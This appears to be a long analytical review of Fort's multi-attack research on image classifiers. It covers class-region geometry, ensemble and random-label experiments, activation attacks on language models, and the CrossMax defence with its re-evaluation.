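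Fort later applied a stricter standard to other researchers' attack on a defence he had helped develop. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports that the attackers meant to stay within 8/255, but their code started each of up to 20 rounds from the already altered image, so the changes accumulated, in some cases up to 160/255. He describes an example at about 83/255 as "clearly visible to human observers". By the same standard, a multi-attack with changes that large could hardly count as small.

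Even a perturbation limited to 8/255 is sometimes enough to change what people see. In the same note, Fort describes showing a lecture audience two images altered within that limit. Choosing from a short list of classes, most of the audience mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the attacked model did. This demonstration is a reason not to assume that a much larger P leaves a picture looking the same, though it was not a controlled study. Fort did not test how people would label his multi-attacked images.

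It is remarkable that one pattern can steer 160 images to 160 arbitrary labels, whatever the size of P, because a linear classifier couldn't do this even with unlimited changes. The result is much weaker as evidence about hidden attacks, because Fort doesn't report how many images a perturbation can convert within 8/255. His plots of success against size don't really supply that number either, since they show the sizes that an unrestricted search passed through. A search designed to stay within the limit might do better at 8/255 than those plots suggest.

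### New images, other networks and later tests

Fort reports no test on held-out images. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built a shared perturbation for models that process both images and text. In *Semantic Router*, they write that Fort's attack "lacks universality and remains effective only within the training set". They make this remark in their survey of earlier work and give no figures with it.

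It is a fair description of what the attack is designed to do, but an experimenter could still learn something by adding P to new images. If P sent a new photograph of a horse to the target of the most similar horse in the batch, that would suggest P exploits features shared by similar pictures. If the new labels had no such pattern, P would seem more specific to the images it was made for. An experimenter could also crop or compress the attacked images slightly before adding P, to see how precisely it depends on them. Fort did not run either test for the multi-attack.

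The experiment also covered a narrow range of networks. The results on batch size and resolution come from a single ImageNet ResNet50. Fort mentions using a smaller ResNet18 to study the effect of architecture, but he gives no separate results for it. For his tests of ensembles and random labels, he trained a four-layer convolutional network and another ResNet50 on CIFAR-10. All of these networks are convolutional, so the results don't cover vision transformers, the other main type of image classifier, which split a picture into patches. None of the networks had been trained to resist attack. Testing one trained against perturbations of 8/255 would be especially informative, since it should respond less strongly to small changes.

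Fort published his code on GitHub, so the experiment would be easy to repeat. However, no one else appears to have published a replication, so the central numbers come from one researcher's runs. There also appears to be no later test of the same attack on other image classifiers. The bibliographic database dblp lists Fort's paper only as a 2023 preprint.

The closest thing to a follow-up is Fort's own *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023), which applied the method to language models. These models continue a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they first turn each token into a list of numbers, called activations. Fort looked for a P that, when added to the activations of the first few tokens, would make the model continue the passage with an exact sequence of tokens he had drawn at random. In the version that corresponds to a multi-attack,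 he used the same P on up to eight passages, each with its own required continuation.

He measured the longest continuation that he could force with a 50% success rate, t_max, and found that

t_max = κ · a / n,

where a is the number of tokens whose activations P changes, n is the number of passages and κ is a constant for each model. For Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, κ was about 119. An attacker who controls the activations of a single token, which are 2,048 numbers in this model, can thus dictate about 119 tokens after one passage, or about 15 after each of eight. The total stays the same, and the passages share it equally. Fort also let the attacker change only a random fraction of the numbers, and t_max fell in proportion.

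Fort takes this as support for the idea that adversarial attacks succeed because the attacker controls far more numbers than the output requires. On that view, a multi-attack places more requirements on the output, and the number of images it can convert should grow in proportion to the number of values in P. The image results fit this only in part. The attack used about 60 pixel values per converted image at 32 by 32 and about 64 at 56 by 56, a nearly constant rate, but it used 115 at 112 by 112 and 312 at 224 by 224. The extra pixels at high resolution may be partly redundant for the network, 1,000 steps may have been too few to make full use of them, or the images still unconverted by then may have been harder to convert. Fort's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

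## Lines and pictures in pixel space, and the count of class regions

A multi-attack needs many starting points, but they can all come from one picture. Fort also took a single image X₀ and looked for one perturbation P whose multiples would make the network give chosen labels: c₁ for X₀ + P, c₂ for X₀ + 2P, and so on. These points lie on a straight line through pixel space. An attacker with such a P could choose between the labels by changing only the perturbation's strength.

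### One image at many strengths

The search works as before, with the loss averaged over the points on the line. A small change to P moves X₀ + 5P five times as far as it moves X₀ + P, so points further along the line tend to have more influence on each step.

The first example starts from a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image of an airplane, and the targets at strengths 1 to 5 are classes 111, 222, 333, 444 and 555. In ImageNet's numbering these are a nematode worm, a kuvasz (a large white dog), a hamster, a tandem bicycle and a fire engine. The network gives the intended label at each of these strengths and for some distance on either side, so the attack tolerates small errors in strength. A second line, at a higher resolution, starts from an image of a container ship and runs through classes 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.

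Fort acknowledges that the perturbation on the airplane is large. The network labeled the unaltered airplane as class 364, the three-toed sloth, which is another sign that ImageNet networks' predictions on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures are uncertain.

A linear classifier could assign the required labels along such a line only by luck, because its logit for each label changes linearly with the strength. If "nematode" has a higher logit than "kuvasz" at strength 1 and a lower one at strength 2, the logit for "kuvasz" must rise faster and start lower. The same holds for each later pair, so the five targets must already rank in the required order on the unaltered image, with "nematode" highest and "fire engine" lowest. Five labels in random order would match that ranking one time in 120, and ten labels would match theirs one time in about 3.6 million. The line through ten classes is therefore good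 evidence of nonlinearity, even though it involves only one image.

Fort also looked for a perturbation whose effect doesn't depend on its strength. He started from a picture of a red-breasted merganser, a diving duck, and optimised P so that the network would classify the perturbed picture as "nematode" at every strength from 1 to 60. This worked, and the label stayed the same up to a strength of about 160.

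This is less remarkable than the line of changing labels, because a linear classifier can do it easily. The label whose logit rises fastest along P eventually has the highest logit and stays highest at every greater strength. A ReLU network behaves the same way far enough out, since each unit can switch only a limited number of times along a straight line, and after the last switch all the logits change linearly. The points far along the line are also hardly images any more. If P changes a pixel value by 2 of the 255 brightness steps, the change at strength 160 is 320 steps, more than the whole range from black to white.

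### A word and a tortoise on a plane

With two perturbations the line becomes a plane. Fort started from a CIFAR-10 picture of a biplane and looked for patterns Pₓ and Pᵧ that would give chosen labels to the points

X₀ + αPₓ + βPᵧ

for whole-number values of α and β. A small bitmap set the target for each of 288 grid points. When he coloured each point by the network's label, "laptop" spelled the word AGI, "turtle" drew the outline of a tortoise, and "daisy" filled the background.

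The task has only three target labels, and most points share a label with their neighbours, so in that respect it is easier than sending 160 images to 160 random targets. But all 288 points derive from one image, and only two patterns determine their positions.

No linear classifier could produce this picture, whatever the size of the perturbations. At any two background points on opposite sides of the letter I, the logit for "daisy" minus the logit for "laptop" is positive. In a linear classifier, this difference at any point on the segment between them is a weighted average of the differences at the two ends, so it is positive there too, and the classifier could not label the letter "laptop". More generally, every class region of a linear classifier is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, and a background with letters in it is not convex.

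Fort took the idea from research on loss landscapes, which show how a network's loss changes as its weights vary and the images stay fixed. He recounts that Skorokhodov and Burtsev found in 2019 that some two-dimensional slices of this landscape trace a bat, a skull, a cow or Saturn, and that Czarnecki and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is a general property of sufficiently large and deep networks.

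The pictures show that such planes exist, but not that they are typical, because an optimiser searched thousands of dimensions for these directions. Most directions near a real photograph show much less variation. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured how sharply the boundary between labels bends near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two small convolutional networks. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and strongly curved in only a few.

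### How Fort estimated the number of regions

Fort used the multi-attack to estimate how many class regions surround an image. He calls his model a "simple toy theory". It divides the space within some distance of each image into N cells, and the network confidently gives a single label throughout each cell. In this model, the arrangement of cells around one image is unrelated to the arrangement around any other, so a perturbation that moves the cat into a "tree" cell moves the tortoise into a cell with some arbitrary label.

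If all C labels are equally likely, a perturbation gives one image its target label with probability 1/C, and it gives all n images their targets with probability (1/C)ⁿ. The attacker has about N different perturbations to choose from, one for each cell, and can expect one of them to work if

N × (1/C)ⁿ ≥ 1, or equivalently N ≥ Cⁿ.

For 160 images and 1,000 labels, N must be at least 1,000¹⁶⁰, or 10⁴⁸⁰. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Fort states the result more loosely as 10 to the power O(100), meaning an exponent of order 100. With exactly 100 images, the bound is 10³⁰⁰, and his conclusion uses 10¹⁰⁰ as an example, so the exponent is known only to within a few hundred.

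Even if we accept its assumptions, the formula gives only a minimum number of class regions, and better attacks would raise it. For the longer run, in which one perturbation converted 483 of 1,024 images, the minimum is about 10¹¹⁴³, after allowing for the many possible sets of 483 images that could have been converted.

### Why two regions can be enough

The estimate depends on the toy model and doesn't follow from the attack's success alone. The geometric counterexample below was constructed to show this and is not a published criticism of Fort.

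Suppose there are two labels, a and b, and n images that all receive the same perturbation P. On image i, the lead of a over b is mᵢ + gᵢ · P, and the n gradients gᵢ are linearly independent. The attacker can then set every lead separately, as in the dimension count for the linear approximation, so a single P can produce any of the 2ⁿ lists of labels. Each image still has only two regions around it, one on either side of a flat boundary. For 160 images, the formula would give 2¹⁶⁰ regions, or about 10⁴⁸.

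The same is true with more labels. If the logits are linear around each image, each label has at most one region there, so 1,000 labels make at most 1,000 regions. Full-resolution images have enough pixel values that 150 of them can have independent gradients for all their leads. If they do, the attacker can produce all 10⁴⁵⁰ possible lists of labels with no more than 1,000 regions around any image.

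The mistake is in the step from N cells to N different perturbations. As with the crossing lines for two images, we can draw every image's boundaries on one map whose points are the possible perturbations. Each area on the map corresponds to a list of n labels, one per image. If ten images each add only one flat boundary, in independent directions, the map has 1,024 areas.

The attacker's choice depends on the number of areas on this combined map. Fort drew his lists at random and the search still succeeded, so a fair share of the 10⁴⁸⁰ possible lists for 160 images can probably be reached, and the combined map probably has a comparable number of areas. This estimate is for all 160 images together, and we can't infer from it how finely the space around any one image is divided.

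This counterexample needs at least as many dimensions as images, but another construction can work in three dimensions. *On the Transversal Number and VC-Dimension of Families of Positive Homothets* (Naszódi and Taschuk, 2009) proves that for any number M, there is a convex solid and a set of M points such that moving the solid without turning it can make it contain any chosen subset of the points and no others. Moving the solid one way is equivalent to moving all the points the other way. So if a classifier assigns label a inside the solid and label b outside it, one shared shift can give the M points any of the 2ᴹ lists of labels, even though the classifier has only two regions, each connected.

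Naszódi and Taschuk start from the bowl-shaped surface z = x² + y², which parallel vertical planes cut in identical parabolas. They put M points on one parabola and a copy of those points on each of 2ᴹ parabolas. They keep a different subset of points in each copy and take the smallest convex solid containing all the kept points. Because the bowl curves everywhere, the solid contains none of the discarded points. To produce a given list of labels, an attacker shifts the original points onto the copy with the right subset. The solid needs a very detailed boundary, with 5,120 corners for ten points, so the complexity is in the boundary's shape rather than the number of regions.

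The plane pictures are better evidence that the class regions have intricate shapes than the multi-attack is, because they don't depend on the toy model. If all the regions were convex, the word AGI couldn't appear on any plane.

### Separate regions or one connected region?

The pictures also don't show how many regions there are. The A, the G and the I are separate patches of "laptop" on the plane, but they may connect elsewhere in pixel space, just as the separate holes a fork makes in a sheet of paper come from prongs that are joined outside the sheet.

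Fawzi and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network. They took two points with the same label and tried to connect them by a path along which the label never changes. Their method first checks the straight line between the points. If the line leaves the region, the method moves the midpoint back inside with the smallest change that restores the label, then repeats the process on each half. One endpoint was always an ordinary photograph. The other was a second photograph with the same label, a photograph of something else perturbed to get that label, or random noise perturbed to get that label. They tried 1,000 pairs of each type and found a path every time.

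This suggests one large connected region for each label, or 1,000 regions in all of pixel space. The regions were not convex, though. Mixtures of two images from the same region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually didn't.

The cells in the toy theory are places where the network is confident, so it also matters whether the network can stay confident along a path. In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) looked for paths on which the loss stays below 0.001, so the network gives the label a probability of at least 99.9%. On GoogLeNet, they connected pairs of photographs in this way after moving a single point on the path. Adversarial images were harder to connect. In one example, joining a golf ball to a revolver altered so that the network classified it as a golf ball, one such move left noticeable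 peaks in the loss, though they report that repeating the procedure removes the peaks.

They also compared the loss along straight lines for 5,000 pairs of each kind. The median peak loss was 1.79 between two photographs of the same class and 5.99 between a photograph and an adversarial image. Adversarial images thus seem to lie in the same region as real examples of the class, but in parts that are harder to reach in a straight line.

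Vrabel and colleagues suggest a reason for this connectedness. Their argument starts with a space divided into small cubes, each given a random label. In two dimensions, a square has only four neighbours, so with many labels the matching squares form small islands. In 150,528 dimensions, a cube shares a face with 301,056 others, and if there are 1,000 equally likely labels, about 300 of those neighbours share its label. Cubes with the same label then join into huge connected networks. So even if the labels around an image were as random as Fort's toy theory assumes, the cells could merge into very few regions. Vrabel and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, because the labels of neighbouring cubes in a real network are far from independent.

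Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested whether class regions have holes, as a ring does. They joined four images with the same label into a closed loop and tried to stretch a surface across it without leaving the region. They succeeded for all 6,000 loops they tried, on six ImageNet networks including a ResNet-50, the type of network used in the multi-attack. To check that the method could detect a hole, they ran it on an artificial region with a known one. It correctly failed to fill the loop whenever the hole was at least as large as the method's resolution, about half a brightness step per pixel, but it missed smaller holes.

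On ResNet-50, the first and simplest surface stayed inside the region for only 15.9% of the loops. The other surfaces needed subdividing and repairing, and the finished surfaces had over 15,000 patches on average. Swaminathan and Akgün point out that a region can be large and connected even if tiny changes push an image out of it. But they used only images that the network already gave the region's label, so their result doesn't extend to the parts of a region that adversarial images occupy.

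Connectedness has been proved only for narrower networks. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, every class region is connected if no hidden layer has more units than there are input values. The proof doesn't cover ResNet50, whose first layer produces about 800,000 numbers from 150,528 inputs.

These findings don't rule out a very large number of cells near an image. The toy theory counts cells within some distance of one image, but the connecting paths may go well outside that distance. A single region that loops in and out could therefore appear as many separate pieces within it. Nobody seems to have counted those pieces, and the multi-attack doesn't provide an indirect count.

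Fort uses the estimate to argue against defences that add misclassified neighbours of each picture to the training data with correct labels, since no one could add 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Changing each value of a full-resolution image by at most one brightness step already gives 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ neighbours, whatever the regions look like. Training on one altered image also changes how the model labels others near it, so a defender doesn't have to correct them one at a time. The argument would be much stronger if each misclassified neighbour sat in its own small region and needed its own correction, but evidence for this is missing.

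### Does the number of images grow with the number of pixels?

The dimension count predicts that the number of images it guarantees will quadruple whenever the resolution doubles, because the number of pixel values grows with the square of the resolution. The toy theory predicts the same growth if the cells have a roughly fixed size. Each extra dimension then multiplies the number of cells, so the logarithm of N, and with it the number of images, grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. Fort instead judged the growth to be roughly logarithmic.

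| Change in resolution | Increase in pixel values | Increase in images converted |
|---|---|---|
| 32 to 56 | 3.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 56 to 112 | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 112 to 224 | 4 times | 1.5 times |

The number of images one perturbation can convert grows almost in proportion to the number of pixel values at first, then much more slowly. But the experiment could not have shown proportional growth up to the largest image size. One perturbation converted 148 images at 56 by 56, so proportional growth would mean 2,368 images at 224 by 224, and the batch contained only 1,024. Every search also stopped after 1,000 steps, whether P had 768 values to adjust or 150,528.

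The slowdown shows that this search, with this batch and number of steps, gained less from each extra pixel at high resolution. It doesn't establish the limit for a shared perturbation or contradict the dimension count. A better test would run every search until it stops improving and find the largest batch that the search can convert completely at each resolution.

### Measuring control in language models

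This limit is hard to study in image classifiers because they have few possible outputs. A language model can produce an output of any length, so an experimenter can keep adding requirements until the attack fails. Fort did this in his December 2023 *Scaling Laws* paper, where the length of output he could dictate was proportional to the number of attacked tokens and inversely proportional to the number of passages sharing P.

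He drew the tokens of both the passages and the continuations at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000, and attacked between one and eight tokens at a time. The search used Adam for 300 steps, with no limit on the size of P.

To compare models, Fort measured both the attacker's input and the model's output in bits. Pythia-1.4B represents each token by 2,048 numbers of 16 bits, so an attacker who controls one token's activations controls 32,768 bits. Choosing one token out of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the 128 tokens that the attacker can dictate amount to about 2,000 bits. The ratio is about 16 input bits for each output bit.

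| Model | Numbers per token | Tokens dictated per attacked token | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 22 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27 | 29 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |

(The figure of 128 for Pythia-1.4B comes from a fit that includes runs in which the attacker changed only some of the numbers. Without those runs it is 119.)

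Fort describes the ratio as "remarkably constant" at about 16 to 25. That holds for the five Pythia models, whose sizes differ by a factor of 40, but Phi-1's ratio is twice the top of that range. Fort also calculates the ratio on the assumption that the model uses all 16 bits of each number. He thinks it probably doesn't, in which case the true ratios are lower.

He tested the idea with a very different attack on Pythia-70M, replacing input tokens instead of changing activations. This attacker controls only about 16 bits per token and had to replace about eight tokens to dictate one output token. That is about 8 input bits per output bit, compared with 22 for the activation attack. The two attacks differ by a factor of about 200 in how many output tokens one attacked token can dictate, but their bit ratios agree to within a factor of three. This is fair support for the view that control depends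 mainly on how much of the input the attacker can set.

In the runs where several passages shared one P, Fort let the attacker control a single token. Each passage was apparently only one token long, so the passages differed only in that token. Eight longer passages would be a closer match to eight photographs.

By this measure, an image classifier is harder to control than Pythia-1.4B. The attacker needs about one number in the language model's activations for each bit of output. Choosing one of 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits, and in the image experiment the attacker needed about 6 pixel values per bit for 32 by 32 images and about 31 for 224 by 224 images.

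A later paper, *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), tests much the same law, although it had a different purpose and doesn't cite Fort. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues studied how much text a model can recover from a single input vector, the list of numbers that normally represents one token. They put an extra vector in front of a text and optimised it, with the model's weights fixed, until the model reproduced the text. In the earlier attack, P had no size limit, so adding it to one token's activations was equivalent to choosing that token's vector freely. For a single passage, the two experiments therefore measure nearly the same thing.

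Kuratov and colleagues' results agree fairly well with the table. They recovered up to 139 tokens of random words from one vector in Pythia-1.4B with at least 99% accuracy, and 72 in Pythia-410M, close to the table's 128 and 70. For Pythia-160M they recovered 65, well above the table's 36. The amount of text also grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model from Meta, reproduced 512 tokens of a book from one vector and 7,168 from 16, where exact proportion would give 8,192.

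Experiments by Kuratov and colleagues also suggest that output is better measured by information than by number of tokens. Llama-3.2-1B recovered up to 512 tokens of ordinary prose from one vector but only 316 tokens of random words, yet the vector's total reduction in the model's uncertainty about the text was nearly equal in the two cases. A vector seems to carry a fixed amount of information, so it can encode more tokens when the model can guess part of the text on its own.

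The ratio of input to output bits is less general than the proportional growth. Converting Kuratov and colleagues' results for random words in the same way gives about 13 to 15 input bits per output bit for the Pythia models and about 6.5 for Llama-3.2-1B, which has the same 2,048 numbers per token as Pythia-1.4B. They suggest that better training lets a model use its input vectors more fully. If so, a better-trained model gives an attacker more control through each number in the input.

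They optimised a separate set of vectors for each text, so they didn't test whether control divides equally when one perturbation is applied to several passages. That part of the law, which matters most for multi-attacks, still appears to rest on one researcher's runs with at most eight passages.

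## Random labels, ensembles and several models at once

Most of the experiments so far varied the images, targets or resolution but kept the classifier fixed. Fort also varied the classifier, first by training a network on random labels and then by averaging several networks into one. Both changes affected how many images a single perturbation could convert.

### Training on random labels

Fort trained a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, then trained another after shuffling the labels among the images. He shuffled them once and kept them fixed, so one picture of a frog might be labelled a truck throughout training and another a ship. The network can learn such labels only by memorising individual pictures. Earlier work had shown that a large enough network can do this perfectly.

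He then attacked each network for 500 steps with a batch of 128 images, each 32 by 32 pixels. The network trained on random labels was easier to attack. More images received their target labels for a given size of P, and the attack could convert more images at once.

Fort shows the counts only as curves. The marks on the vertical axis run from 20 to 80 images, so neither search seems to have come close to converting all 128. An attacker could nearly reach the lowest mark by pushing every image to the most common target label. If the targets are drawn at random from ten labels, that label appears about 18 times in 128.

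The perturbations were very large. The axis marks for the L-infinity norm go up to 800 out of 255, more than three times the difference between black and white. Those for the L2 ratio go up to 1, where the typical change to a pixel value equals the full range. If the curves extend that far, their ends show how the networks respond to inputs that are no longer images. The comparison at smaller sizes matters more, but Fort doesn't say how large the gap was there.

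Even the easier network was harder to control than the linear dimension count suggests. The count allows up to 341 images at this resolution with ten labels, but it holds only for small perturbations, and the search may also have needed more than 500 steps.

Fort notes that learning random labels differs "in many ways" from learning meaningful ones, but he doesn't test why it makes multi-attacks easier. One possible explanation is that a network trained on correct labels can treat all frogs alike, so a shared perturbation tends to move them in the same direction. A network trained on random labels must learn to call one frog a truck and a similar frog a ship. The gradients for similar images may then point in more varied directions, which would give the attacker more freedom to assign labels.

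Another possibility is that memorising leaves each image closer to a boundary, so that smaller changes are enough. This would explain why the network is easier to attack at a given strength, even if the gradients are no more varied. The network has memorised labels only for its training images, so it may also matter whether the 128 images were among them, which Fort doesn't say. An experimenter could separate these explanations by measuring the angles between gradients and the distances to the nearest boundary in both networks, on training images and on held-out ones. It would also help to train several networks of each kind, because Fort appears to compare only one of each.

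### Averaging several networks

For the ensemble test, Fort trained ten small four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each from a different random starting point. He combined some or all of them by averaging their logits, then searched for a single perturbation that would make the ensemble assign 128 images their target labels. He ran the search three times for each ensemble size, again for 500 steps at 32 by 32 pixels.

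The search converted fewer images to the attacker's labels as the ensemble grew. Fort again gives no exact counts, but the axis marks run from 60 to 95, so about half the images seem to have received the attacker's labels even with the largest ensemble. That is far more than the 18 or so that would match if every image received the same label.

Averaging doesn't increase the number of conditions that P has to meet. An ensemble still produces one list of ten logits for each image, so 128 images impose 128 × 9 = 1,152 conditions, whether the ensemble has two members or ten. But each condition now depends on all the networks. A change that raises the target's logit in only one of ten networks raises the average by a tenth as much.

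How much an ensemble hinders the attacker depends on how similar its networks are. Suppose m networks each have a gradient of length g on some image. If the gradients all point the same way, their average also has length g, and the ensemble is no harder to attack than a single network. If they are at right angles to one another, the average has length g/√m, and in the linear approximation P has to be √m times as long to close the same gap, or about 3.2 times as long for ten networks.

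Fort's attacker needed to shift only the ensemble's average, which can happen while several members still give the original label. Fooling every member separately would impose many more conditions. With ten networks and 128 images there would be 11,520, far more than the 3,072 pixel values, and the linear count would guarantee success for only 34 images.

Converting fewer images in larger ensembles after 500 steps doesn't prove that those ensembles are robust. Adam's step size is roughly constant, so a perturbation three times as long may take about three times as many steps. Fort doesn't report whether the counts had stopped rising when the search ended, and a longer search might have converted just as many images in the large ensembles. In that case, it would be useful to know how large P had to be, because a defence that forces the attacker to make more visible changes still has some value.

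Fort sees his result as part of a broader trend in which ensembles are harder to attack, but the evidence for that trend is mixed. *CARE* (2024), a study of ensembles in security applications, reviews earlier work on both sides and concludes that it is still unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust. Much of the contrary evidence comes from adaptive attacks, which the attacker tailors to the defence. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) used such attacks on an ensemble defence based on transforming the input and found that it "cannot provide expected robustness".

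### A different label from each model

An attacker can try to make each model return a label chosen for that model on the same altered image, instead of averaging the models, as Megyeri and colleagues did. In their opening example, six ImageNet classifiers label the same altered picture of a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, as a bison, a balloon, a pole, an acorn, a washbasin and a custard apple.

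Their search extends DeepFool, an earlier attack on single models. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear near the image, computes the shortest step to the nearest boundary between labels, takes it, and repeats with new gradients until the label changes. A version that aims for a chosen label divides the gap between the highest competing logit and the target's logit by the length of the gap's gradient. The result, d, would be the distance to the boundary if the model were linear.

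With several models, each has its own distance dᵢ and its own direction wᵢ, the gradient of its gap scaled to length 1. The step r has to satisfy

wᵢ · r ≤ −dᵢ

for every model i that doesn't yet give its target label. Finding the shortest such r exactly is slow, and the answer is only approximate anyway because the models aren't linear. Megyeri and colleagues therefore tried three shortcuts:

- **Largest gap:** take the DeepFool step for the model that is furthest from its target label.
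- **Average:** move in the average of the models' directions, giving more weight to those with larger gaps.
- **All at once:** use a standard formula from linear algebra, the pseudo-inverse, to find the shortest step that would bring every remaining model exactly to its boundary.

They also capped the length of each step, because the linear approximation becomes unreliable further from the image. Smaller steps led to smaller perturbations but took more iterations.

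They tested three small networks with different architectures, all designed for mobile phones, and three DenseNets, which share an architecture but differ in size. They attacked each group separately and then all six models together. For each attack, they started with 100 ImageNet training images and kept those that every attacked model classified correctly, which left 53 for the mobile networks, 74 for the DenseNets and 52 for all six.

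| Pattern | Labels required |
|---|---|
| Random | A separate random label for each model |
| Reverse | The same label for every model, chosen because the models jointly rank it lowest |
| Diverse | Low-ranked labels, chosen so that the models' gradients conflict as much as possible |
| Consistent | Any wrong label, as long as all the models agree on it |

Every attack succeeded, for every pattern and every set. The perturbations were also small. Even for all six models, the typical change to a pixel value was less than 1% of its range, and Megyeri and colleagues judged the changes imperceptible. (They show the altered pictures with the largest perturbations but don't report a test with human viewers.)

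The dimension count makes this success less surprising. Six models with 1,000 labels impose 5,994 conditions on one image, and the attacker has 150,528 pixel values to adjust. Fort's 160 images imposed almost 27 times as many conditions. We can't predict from this count how large the perturbation has to be, so the perturbation's small size is the more informative result.

### What the models have in common

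Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, though the rate varied widely. When two models also make the same mistake, a natural explanation is that they rely on the same misleading patterns in the pixels. The results from the six ImageNet models show that this overlap is incomplete. A single perturbation of less than 1% can make one model answer "bison" and another "acorn", which would be impossible if they all responded identically to small changes.

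Models can share many weaknesses and still differ in enough other directions for an attacker to make them give different answers. When a perturbation computed on one model also fools another, the attacker hasn't tried to make the second model behave differently. Megyeri and colleagues did try to get different answers, and used the gradients of every model to do so.

The consistent pattern needed the smallest perturbations, but in that test the attacker could use whichever shared wrong label was easiest to reach, whereas the random pattern fixed the labels in advance. The reverse pattern also requires a shared label, but a particularly unlikely one. These results therefore don't show that models are easiest to fool when they all make the same mistake. A fairer test, which none of the four patterns provides, would compare the perturbations needed when all six models share one random label with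 those needed when each model has its own.

Megyeri and colleagues expected the DenseNets to be harder to attack together than the mobile networks, because similar models should be difficult to push towards unrelated labels. But the mobile networks needed somewhat larger perturbations, even though they were generally easier to fool individually. One possible reason is that networks with different architectures share fewer sensitive directions, so the attacker needs a separate change for each. The comparison can't establish this, because each set had only three models and filtering left different images for the two sets.

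Research on ensemble defences tries to reduce the overlap, often by making the members more diverse. *Training Robust Ensembles Requires Rethinking Lipschitz Continuity* attributes this approach to earlier work reporting that a given adversarial example is unlikely to fool most members of an ensemble. The paper also finds that limiting how quickly a model's output can change with its input makes a single model more robust but helps less in training robust ensembles. Diversity may protect against an attacker who has to guess what the models are like, but it offers much less protection when the attacker can compute every model's gradients, as Megyeri and colleagues could.

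### A defence built from ensembles

A year after the multi-attack paper, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that combines several kinds of ensemble. The defence is meant to make a classifier respond to pictures more as people do, without using adversarial training, the standard defence, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data.

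First, the classifier receives several versions of each picture at once. For CIFAR images, these are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, and each gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels and small changes of contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this to the small movements of the human eye. They also say it reduces the number of dimensions available to the attacker, an idea they take from the multi-attack paper, where one perturbation could convert fewer images at lower resolutions.

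They then trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer of a ResNet152 and attacked the network's final answer within the usual limit of 8/255. Only the classifiers on the last few layers switched to the attacker's label, while most of the earlier ones still recognised the original object. Attacks on early or middle layers likewise affected mainly the layers nearby. They concluded that the layers could serve as an ensemble within a single network.

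The method of combining predictions matters because an average is easy to distort. Suppose three networks give "cat" and "tree" the logits (5, 0), (5, 0) and (0, 20). The average is about 3.3 for "cat" and 6.7 for "tree", so one badly fooled network outweighs the other two. The median is 5 for "cat" and 0 for "tree", which gives the right answer, "cat".

But a median alone doesn't stop an attacker who knows about it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained ten ResNet18 networks and measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. At the standard limit of 8/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0% whether they combined the networks' logits by average or by median. This tests ordinary ensembles more directly than the multi-attack result does.

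Their alternative, CrossMax, first subtracts each network's highest logit from all its logits, so that no network can dominate just by producing large numbers. Next, it subtracts from each label's values the highest value any network now gives that label, so that no label can win because of one extreme prediction. Finally, it takes each label's median value across the networks, or the third-highest value when the predictions come from layers of the same network. At 4/255, the ten networks had a robust accuracy of 22% with both subtractions in this order, 0% with the order reversed, and 4% with the median alone.

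Their strongest version without adversarial training combined three networks, each an ensemble of its own layers. They reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under RobustBench's standard attacks at 8/255. The best adversarially trained models on the leaderboard had 73.7% and 42.7%. They reported about 78% and 51% after adding light adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 images, so sampling error alone is about four percentage points.

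### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr disputed these results within months, in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). Gradient masking means that a model's gradients no longer lead an attacker to adversarial examples, although those examples still exist. Random noise can cause it, because the gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next draw. Operations that select a single value, such as a maximum or a median, can also cause it, because the gradient then reflects only the selected predictions. Standard attacks fail against such a model, which makes it look more robust than it is. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had thought it very unlikely that CrossMax was masking gradients.

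The first version of the re-evaluation reported a robust accuracy near zero, but an error in its code let the changes accumulate far beyond 8/255. Zhang agreed with Fort's diagnosis by email in December 2024, and Tramèr publicly called the error "an unfortunate mistake".

With the error corrected, Zhang and colleagues' attack still reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, this time with perturbations within 8/255.

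| Model and test at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained model on the 2024 leaderboard | 73.7% | 42.7% |
| Fort and Lakshminarayanan's strongest version without adversarial training, standard attacks | 72% | 48% |
| Version attacked by Zhang and colleagues, before their attack | 62% | 48% |
| The same version, after their corrected attack | 11% | 14% |
| Fort's stronger version, his own adaptive attack | not reported | above 20% |

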